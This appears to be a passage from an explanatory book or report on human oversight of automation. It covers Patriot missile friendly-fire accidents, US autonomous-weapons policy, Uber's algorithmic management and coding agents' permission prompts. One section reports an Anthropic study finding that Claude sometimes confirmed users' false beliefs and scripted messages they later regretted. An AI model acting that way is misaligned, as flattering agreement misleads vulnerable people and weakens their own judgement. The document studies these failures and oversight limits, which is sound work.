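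The staffing figures from two months later show how fast this can happen. Suppose 700 cars each send a 30-second question within a few seconds of one another. Each of the 70 agents has ten to answer, so the last car waits about five minutes. Meanwhile, the first cars have reached the next dead traffic light and sent another question. If every car needs help after two minutes of driving, the formula gives a fan-out of 120/30 + 1, or five vehicles per agent. The 70 agents can then look after 350 cars, compared with 3,000 on an ordinary day.

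Waiting for a remote assistant's answer is a safe response for one car, but many cars waiting at junctions can block streets, including for fire engines and ambulances. Hiring enough remote assistants for the busiest hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo instead gave its cars information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights are out. This shortens the queue of requests by letting cars make some decisions without human confirmation, and its safety depends on how often that confirmation had been preventing mistakes.

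## Patriot missile batteries and the US rule on autonomous weapons

The Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its operators may have a minute or less to decide whether a threat is real. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board. The United States later adopted Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons of this kind to allow room for human judgement but does not specify how much.

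### The two modes

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and a computer in the control station classifies each one by its flight path and other characteristics. The battery also sends a coded query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the computer's classifications as icons on a screen. A wrong classification therefore looks the same to them as a correct one.

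John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defence, describes the Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

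Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* quotes Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, describing the system's operations as automated with a "man-in-the-loop" override. That phrase is misleading for automatic mode, in which the system proceeds to launch without human action.

Engineers took the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to manage each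 step. The Army was impressed, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then cut operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, RAF Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft slightly below 18,000 feet, killing him and the navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

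The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It seemed to be coming straight at them, and it did not reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. They were so broad that an aircraft descending towards its airfield could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

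The Tornado did not answer the query because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power. The cockpit did not display the fault. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The inquiry counted the missing code as a contributory factor, although the Tornado's equipment might not have answered that code either if it had no power.

The crew had little chance of getting a second opinion. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry says the battery was operating autonomously, by which it means that the battery was working alone, and it describes the crew as deciding to launch.

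A person therefore seems to have approved this shot, but the approval gave little protection because nearly everything the crew knew about the target came from the system. Waiting would have helped more, since the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

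### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This effectively required a person's consent in a system that was set to fire unless an operator stopped it.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused a battery to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor's seeker began to search for a target, it detected the F/A-18.

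The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. This was a mode error, which the pilot flying Air France 447 may also have made. The new procedure made the error more likely because "ready" still sounded like a preparation, even though it would now cause a battery to fire if it was in automatic mode with a target on the screen.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The recommendation also fits the idea of the moral crumple zone.

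Hawley is not neutral, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and the accidents proved him right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, also found that crews had relied too heavily on automation. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

### When to trust an alarm

The Board reported that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. This protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

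How much an operator should trust an alarm depends on this ratio as well as on the computer's accuracy. Suppose the computer recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. With nine missiles and 41,000 flights, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones. Almost a third of its alarms would be false, so a crew should hesitate before firing. If the enemy had launched 900 missiles, the computer would still raise about four false alarms, but out of more than 900 in total, so a crew could sensibly fire at every alarm.

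The actual record was close to this example. Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that a report by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Yet those two errors amount to only one mistake in about 20,000 friendly flights. A crew could have watched thousands of aircraft pass safely and concluded that the system was almost never wrong, but they needed to know how often it was wrong when it told them to shoot.

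The Army's head of air defence, Major General Michael Vane, asked for a study of the crews. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he complained of a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation". In an email that Hawley quotes, Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, however, noticed the symbol, queried it and acted within the minute. They appear to have been alert and believed what they saw, which is closer to automation bias than to a lapse of attention. Better vigilance would not have helped them unless they also had a reason to doubt the symbol and some way to check it.

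Their training gave them neither, because it concentrated on recognising generic threats instead of identifying false alarms. The Army has since taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that the Army routinely reassigned operators before they became proficient. In tests, similar incidents still occurred when events did not follow the script.

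The Defense Science Board reasonably recommended giving operators more control, but people with more control can still misread a target. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the Patriot accidents alongside the shooting down of three airliners. One was Iran Air flight 655, which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded it climbing.

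### The case for speed

Automatic fire has a strong military justification. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to check and approve each shot, the operator can approve only six, and the other 14 missiles get through however good the interceptors are. Hawley accepts that a mass attack requires a high level of automation, and he warns that operators can also trust a system too little. According to the Defense Science Board, none of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged in 2003 caused any damage or loss of life.

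After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force adopted the opposite policy and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain that authorisation, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed the Patriot from the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

But the need for speed is a better reason for automatic fire at a volley of missiles that several radars have confirmed than at a single track from one battery. And it does not apply to decisions that people can make in advance. The classification criteria, the IFF codes and the route back to Kuwait were in place before the Tornado appeared on the screen, and the British inquiry found fault with each of them. This agrees with Wiener's argument that people who cannot interfere in time must get the machine's purpose right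 beforehand.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, classifies a weapon by whether a person or the weapon itself selects targets after activation. Under this definition, the Patriot is semi-autonomous in one of its two modes and autonomous in the other.

| Class of weapon | Who selects the target | Patriot equivalent |
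|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects an individual target or a specific group of targets. | Semi-automatic mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects it, but an operator can step in and end the engagement. | Automatic mode |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon selects it, and no operator can intervene. | None |

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is clearer in the written rule than in a control station. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank targets and present them to the operator, as long as the operator decides which to engage. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made that decision, but they based it on information the computer had supplied.

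The directive also leaves unclear how specific a group of targets must be. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. When the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, or whether this would count as selecting new targets.

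The central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the earlier version of the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained the phrase "human in the loop". According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

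Some of the detailed requirements are firmer. The armed forces must test weapons under realistic conditions and train operators in their limitations. Displays must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. This last rule directly addresses the F/A-18 accident, where the tactical director needed to know that a ready launcher would fire. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require the operator to have any information from outside the weapon, so a crew with one minute to decide and only a single icon on a display to judge by might still meet its requirements.

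New autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts supervised weapons from this approval if they defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment, not people. A new system like the Patriot, used against missiles, would probably be exempt. The exemption exists because these weapons must act quickly, but it removes an extra review from the type of weapon involved in both accidents. The testing and training rules still apply.

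Human Rights Watch (2023) also objects that the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, and that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. It wants limits on the waivers. It also wants a national law and a treaty that prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

### Orders and intent

"Bring your launchers to ready" was a detailed order, since it named an action without giving its purpose. Under mission command, a superior explains the aim and the limits and leaves the method to the subordinate. The practice developed in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose commanders could not direct a fast-moving battle by messenger. The US Army has since adopted it.

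An officer might order a platoon to guard a bridge until noon. If the bridge has already collapsed when the soldiers arrive, they can obey the order only by guarding the ruins. If the officer had instead told them to keep the enemy from crossing the river before noon, they could look for the nearest ford.

This works because the soldiers and the officer share a great deal of unstated knowledge. The soldiers know not to block their own army's retreat, and they can report back if the aim no longer makes sense. A human gun crew that heard the tactical director's order might have asked whether he wanted them to fire. The Patriot's software had no access to his purpose, and its conditions for firing, a target and a ready launcher, were met.

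A machine commanded by intent would need some representation of the aim, including limits so obvious that the commander leaves them out. It would have to detect when events had made the plan unsuitable, and request instructions when it could not determine what the commander would want. The commander would need to know how the machine interprets aims in unfamiliar situations. Officers learn this about subordinates by working with them, and they would have to learn it about a machine through trials that go well beyond the expected cases. Even then, there may be no time to consult the commander when a missile is a minute away.

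Directive 3000.09 includes a modest version of command by intent. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intend, or else stop or get further input. These limits can restrain a weapon that strays or loiters too long. They would not have prevented either Patriot accident, because both missiles flew towards the wrong object at a plausible time and place.

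Just Security describes proposals by the company Scale AI for "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out actions in several steps. The directive's categories concern individual weapons, and it is not clear where software that plans an operation would fit.

### Revisions and negotiations

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct.

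In the same month, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would specify more of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that weapons would have to allow human supervision, intervention and a return to manual control, give their controllers adequate data, and keep records of how they selected targets. Such records would help investigators, who had too little data to explain the Patriot accidents fully. The conditions do not include a minimum time for the human to decide.

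The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months before the memo.

International negotiations have moved more slowly. The United Nations called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and a group of government experts was still discussing draft text in 2025. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The United States and China have agreed more easily on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. The Senate draft would write a similar rule into American law, but neither that rule nor the presidents'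 statement would affect a Patriot battery.

### Tracking and tracing

Many participants in the UN debate have asked for "meaningful human control", another phrase without an agreed definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to systems of people and machines, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

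The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and with the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that its conduct can be traced to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results. Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, so an automatic weapon could in principle meet both. Requiring approval before firing does not rule out a weapon failing both.

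In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had reason to protect themselves from missiles and to spare friendly aircraft. The system responded to the second reason only through a substitute, the IFF reply. A working reply would have prevented the launch, so the system did track that reason to some extent, but only while the equipment worked. This weakness was foreseeable, since IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, as the Defense Science Board noted. The Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

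Tracing is harder to establish. The crew could operate the battery, but their training had taught them to trust it rather than to understand when it would be wrong. Hawley understood its weaknesses but had no authority over how the Army used it, and the commanders who had that authority had not accepted the warnings. If tracing requires one person to have both understanding and authority, the Tornado case probably doesn't meet the requirement, even though many people contributed to the outcome and several could have prevented it.

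The F/A-18 case fails more plainly. The tactical director wanted the launchers to prepare, but the battery's behaviour depended on their status, not on his intention. He would have needed to give a different order to get the result he wanted. He also lacked the understanding that tracing requires, at least at that moment, because he was not thinking of the automatic mode.

The tracking condition is difficult to apply because any mistake can look like a failure to respond to some reason. A human sentry who shoots a friend in the dark has failed to respond to a relevant fact, but few people would conclude that sentries are outside human control. The condition is more useful if it concerns how a system behaves across the situations it is likely to meet. One misidentified aircraft would then not prove a loss of control, but criteria that could not distinguish a missile from a landing aircraft,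 in airspace full of friendly aircraft, would be strong evidence of it.

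## Ride-hailing platforms and chatbots that steer without giving orders

The pilots, safety drivers and missile crews in the earlier cases were supposed to supervise a machine. At Uber, it is mostly the software that supervises the driver. It offers the work, records how the driver does it and can end the arrangement, but it rarely gives an order. Drivers choose their own hours and can decline a trip, just as someone who asks a chatbot how to answer a hurtful message can ignore the reply. If these systems control people, they do so largely through the control of premises that Simon and Perrow described in organisations.

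*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) is a study of Uber drivers based on about 1,350 posts and other items gathered from five online driver forums between December 2014 and September 2015, and on long interviews with seven drivers. Drivers who use forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than others, so the study cannot show how common their complaints were, but it is better evidence of how the app worked at the time.

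### Six mechanisms of algorithmic management

Algorithmic management means using software to do a manager's work, such as assigning tasks and judging performance. In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) divide it into six mechanisms. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending choices. They evaluate workers by recording and rating what they do, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. Foremen, assembly lines and rule books did all this before computers, but software can do it continuously and in ways workers cannot inspect.

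Uber restricted information most obviously when it offered a trip. The driver had about 15 seconds to accept, without seeing the destination or the fare. One driver in Raleigh complained that he might drive 15 minutes to take someone half a mile. In Savannah, where the minimum fare was $5, Uber kept a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, which left the driver with $3.20 at most, before paying for fuel. One argument for hiding destinations is that drivers who could see them might refuse to serve certain neighbourhoods, but hiding them also leaves drivers accepting poorly paid trips they might have declined.

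The surge map was a recommendation: it coloured the areas where high demand had temporarily raised fares, and drivers decided whether to go there. But the fare depended on the passenger's location, not the driver's. A driver who entered an area showing 3.5 times the normal fare could receive a request from a neighbouring area at 1.5 times, so a trip that normally cost $10 would bring in $15 instead of $35, before commission. If many drivers followed the map, the shortage of drivers ended and the higher fare disappeared. Forum members routinely advised newcomers not to chase the surge.

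Uber drivers who tried to log off might see a message saying that demand was very high in their area, followed by "Make more money, don't stop now!" Some kept driving despite being very tired. Uber also sent forecasts of busy periods in much the same language it used for current demand. One driver asked why Uber had announced the biggest night of the year when "everything is dead". A support agent replied that predictions based on previous years would never be completely accurate.

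Uber recorded drivers' routes, acceptances and cancellations, and had passengers rate the drivers from one to five stars. Drivers generally needed an average of about 4.6 over their last 500 rated trips, so they could lose 200 stars from a perfect score. Two hundred four-star ratings would use up this allowance, as would 50 one-star ratings. A passenger who gave four stars to mean "good" therefore moved the driver closer to removal. Passengers could not rate Uber separately in the app, so annoyance at a high fare might also lower the driver's score.

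Many drivers offered bottled water and phone chargers, and tried to judge whether each passenger wanted to talk. Uber emailed drivers descriptions of what highly rated drivers did. It argued in a lawsuit that these were only suggestions, but a suggestion is hard to distinguish from an instruction when a driver who ignores it may lose work.

Uber could "deactivate" drivers, suspending or permanently removing them, for low ratings or too many cancellations. It could also replace them easily, as the number of its US drivers grew from 160,000 to 400,000 in a year. It guaranteed hourly earnings to some drivers, who typically had to accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour and stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour to qualify. Drivers could choose whether to opt in, but those who did worked something close to an ordinary shift.

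The mechanisms overlap. Surge pricing both suggested where drivers should go and rewarded them for going there, but drivers could get into trouble for pursuing that reward too aggressively. After a passenger complained that a driver had cancelled a trip to wait for higher fares, a support agent warned the driver that more complaints could lead to deactivation.

### What drivers do on their own initiative

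Many Uber drivers studied the app closely, unlike the busy people in laboratory studies who often stopped checking a reliable machine they supervised. The drivers had money at stake, and the app often disappointed them. They posted screenshots on forums, compared how long surges lasted in different cities and experimented with ways to trigger or exploit them. Some ignored the prompts to keep driving. Others put up signs explaining that four stars was a failing grade, or ended a trip early to reduce the fare in the hope of a better rating.

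Drivers also collected evidence. Uber cut one Austin-area driver's pay for a trip roughly in half because the passenger claimed he had taken an inefficient route. He sent in dashcam footage of the drunk passenger directing him turn by turn, and Uber restored the money. Uber had its own record of the route, but the driver needed a separate record to challenge the company's interpretation.

Kellogg and colleagues call such resistance "algoactivism", a term that also covers organising and lawsuits. But *Understanding Algorithmic Control in the Gig Economy* (2022) notes that gig workers do not see algorithmic control as wholly bad. A Seattle driver whom Rosenblat and Stark interviewed liked the tracking because it discouraged drivers from taking passengers the long way round.

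These drivers kept plenty of initiative, but they mostly used it to work around decisions Uber had already made. They could not find out a trip's destination before accepting it. Their contract allowed them to negotiate a lower fare, but not a higher one.

Drivers did control their hours, and they evidently valued this. In a 2015 survey commissioned by Uber, 85% of respondents said flexibility was a major reason for driving. Uber had an interest in the answer, and the figure does not show how much pay drivers would give up for flexibility. It also may not reflect the views of those who quit, and little more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active about a year later. Still, 85% is too large a majority to dismiss. A parent who can stop work whenever a child is ill has a freedom that many employees lack, even if an app closely manages the parent's work.

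Low fares can reduce this freedom even if no rule about hours changes. Uber cut its standard New York fares by 20% in January 2016. A driver who had earned $600 in a 30-hour week would need 37.5 hours to earn that again if trips per hour stayed the same. Uber argued that lower fares would attract more passengers and raise hourly earnings. Drivers on the forums called this "Uber math" and said they had to work longer.

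### The hypernudge

A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option, without forbidding the others or greatly changing what they cost. A canteen might put fruit at eye level. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for a choice setting that software continuously adjusts to one person, using data about that person and many others. In a canteen, such software could record what each customer reached for and use that record, along with data about other customers, to rearrange the shelves before the customer's next visit.

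Nudges tailored to each person are harder to resist collectively. Uber drivers could study the surge map together because they could compare screenshots of the same areas. If each driver saw a map adjusted to their own habits, drivers would learn much less from one another's experience.

Uber's methods only partly fit the idea of personalised steering. Kellogg and colleagues report that Uber nudged individual drivers to go home after three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe, which shows that such steering can serve a good purpose. The prompt that drivers saw when they tried to log off responded to the time and place, but Rosenblat and Stark do not show that Uber adapted it to what had worked on a particular driver before.

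A chatbot adapts to the individual much more fully than a ride-hailing platform does, because it writes each reply for one user based on everything that user has said in the conversation. It is less clear that anyone is using the chatbot to steer the user towards a chosen goal.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic. One AI model removed conversations where the question of who is in charge hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The second model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases.

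By the study's definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS may be just as able to get where they want to go. The study's subject therefore differs from the deskilling that researchers looked for among colonoscopists.

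The researchers measured the potential for disempowerment because a conversation seldom reveals what a person truly values. In a post about the study, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. Claude might distort the user's beliefs by agreeing without question, or their values by telling them to put self-protection before communication. It might also write a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged and later regrets.

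| Potential for distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These approximate rates average over very different uses. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The potential was also higher when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis.

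Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing with users than by inventing facts. In some severe cases it told people that their suspicions of organised surveillance were "CONFIRMED". When it risked distorting users' actions, it most often did so by supplying a complete script, and some users returned for the next message as soon as they had used the last. Most users in these conversations had asked what to say or whether they were wrong, and they seldom argued with the answer.

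The researchers also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own, but stayed above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. This makes sense, because unlike someone who regrets sending a message, someone who believes a false story does not know that anything went wrong.

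A company that trained its chatbot only to please users could therefore make it more disempowering. The researchers tested this using a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the highest-scoring replies made little difference to the share that were disempowering. On these prompts, ordinary training pressure did not seem to make the problem much worse, but it did not correct it either.

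### What conversation records leave out

Suppose a user asks Claude for a break-up message, answers "perfect" and closes the window. The conversation looks the same whether the user then sends the message, rewrites it, shows it to a friend or deletes it. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so they could learn what the user did with the message only if the user mentioned it.

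The researchers found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, and signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They consider these figures probable lower bounds, because people may regret a message without returning to tell the chatbot. But misclassification could make the figures too high. The model looked for such signs only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe, about 13,000 of which had received that rating for actions. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred of those 13,000, about half of the 270 cases would be mistakes.

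Even a perfect classifier could not determine what would have happened without Claude. Someone who regretted a message Claude drafted might have written a worse one alone. The records also do not show whether people who repeatedly ask what to say gradually stop deciding for themselves, which is the effect most relevant to initiative. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who chose to give ratings may have changed too.

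To learn more, researchers would need to interview users, follow them across many conversations and run randomised trials. Outside researchers would also need access to the data. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often choose the questions for the usage analyses they publish. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage.

### When influence amounts to control

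Everyone is influenced by other people and by how choices are presented, so influence alone cannot make these cases troubling. Three criteria help distinguish influence from control: whether the person can see the influence, foresee it, and refuse it without penalty.

| Influence | Can the person see it? | Can the person foresee it? | Can the person refuse it without penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's hidden destinations | Drivers know that something is missing, but not what. | They know it will happen, but not which trips will lose money. | No. Refusing or cancelling too many trips can cost them access to the app. |
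| The surge map | Yes | Only roughly, because a surge may end before they arrive. | Yes, although cancelling trips to wait for a surge is risky. |
| The prompt to keep driving | Yes, but drivers cannot check the claim about demand. | Yes, after the first few times. | Yes |
| Passenger ratings | Drivers see their average, but often not the reason for a low score. | Partly | No |
| A message scripted by a chatbot | Users see the words, but not the alternatives. | Largely, because they asked for it. | Yes |
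| A chatbot's agreement with a false belief | Users see the agreement, but not that it is unwarranted. | Usually not | Yes, but they have no apparent reason to. |

Either a penalty or concealment can be enough for control, so it would be a mistake to add up the answers. A foreman's order is visible and may be predictable, but it is still control if the worker loses a day's pay for refusing. A navigation app that leaves a route off the screen controls the driver's choice without any penalty. Whether the person could foresee the influence matters less by itself. A friend's advice may come as a surprise, but nobody would call it control if the person can recognize it as advice and ignore it.

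By this test, Uber controlled drivers through ratings and hidden destinations. Its log-off prompt was closer to persuasion, at least when the prompt's claim about demand was true. If the claim was false, the driver could still refuse, but would be relying on information from Uber that the driver could not check. The narrow question put to Waymo's remote assistant raised a similar problem.

The hardest question is what counts as a penalty. A driver who declined an hourly guarantee lost only a bonus and could still earn ordinary fares. But if ordinary fares fell too low to live on, the bonus would in effect be the wage, and declining it would be very costly. A student who drives for extra money might therefore be free to refuse an offer that a driver with rent to pay could not afford to turn down.

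The chatbot cases are different because nobody punished users for disagreeing. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily gave up their judgement and Claude went along. That seems a fair account of someone who requests a script and understands what they are getting. It is less convincing for someone who asks "am I crazy?" and receives false confirmation, since that person was trying to check a belief. But Claude was following the user's own suspicions rather than leading them towards an outcome that Anthropic had chosen. This influence is harmful, but "control" would be a better name if a company knowingly trained a chatbot to agree with people to keep them using it.

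### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 to protect the roughly 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps. The directive presumes that a platform's workers are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A worker's legal status therefore depends partly on when influence amounts to control.

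The directive also regulates algorithmic management. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions, including how these systems evaluate their performance. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can also have a person review significant decisions and can contest those that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and give workers a private channel to talk to one another.

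Disclosure helps workers understand and predict how a platform steers them, but it does not remove the consequences of refusing. A driver who knows how declined trips affect an account may still feel unable to decline an unsafe one. Drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides for this reason. Employee status may help more, because a driver with a guaranteed minimum wage can better afford to turn down a trip or a bonus.

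The rule on dismissals is a form of management by consent. A Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas shows why a check is needed. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. But a reviewer who sees only a low rating and a recommendation to suspend is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that saw only a missile symbol. To catch mistakes, reviewers need other evidence, such as the driver's account or camera footage, and enough time to consider it.

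The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). This should rule out some of the most intrusive hypernudges, such as prompting a driver to keep driving when software detects that they are anxious about money. The ban covers only platform workers, so it does not protect people who confide in a chatbot.

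EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had enacted parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

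The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay in enacting a directive on whistleblowers. Meanwhile, workers elsewhere must rely on other laws, which can still be effective. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers, although the Netherlands had not yet enacted the directive.

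## Software agents that ask for permission

In a software agent, a language model works towards a goal by operating other software, so it can edit files, run commands, browse websites or make payments. It can also send messages, including ones its user later regrets, whereas a chatbot can only draft them for the user to send. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers, who use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and test software. The programmer is both operator and overseer, and usually wants the work finished quickly.

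The usual safeguard has been the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its main subscription plans would start with a second AI model, rather than the user, checking the agent's actions. The company's reason was that people approve almost every prompt, including most of the dangerous ones.

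### From a request to an action

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how an agent turns a request into actions. The language model interprets the goal and divides it into steps, and an "action layer" carries them out using files, programs and online services. The model reads each result before choosing the next step. A coding agent asked to fix a failing test may search for the relevant file, change a line, run the test, read the new error and change another line. Because the user chooses none of these steps, Passi and Singh distinguish delegating action from delegating discretion, the judgement about how to do the task.

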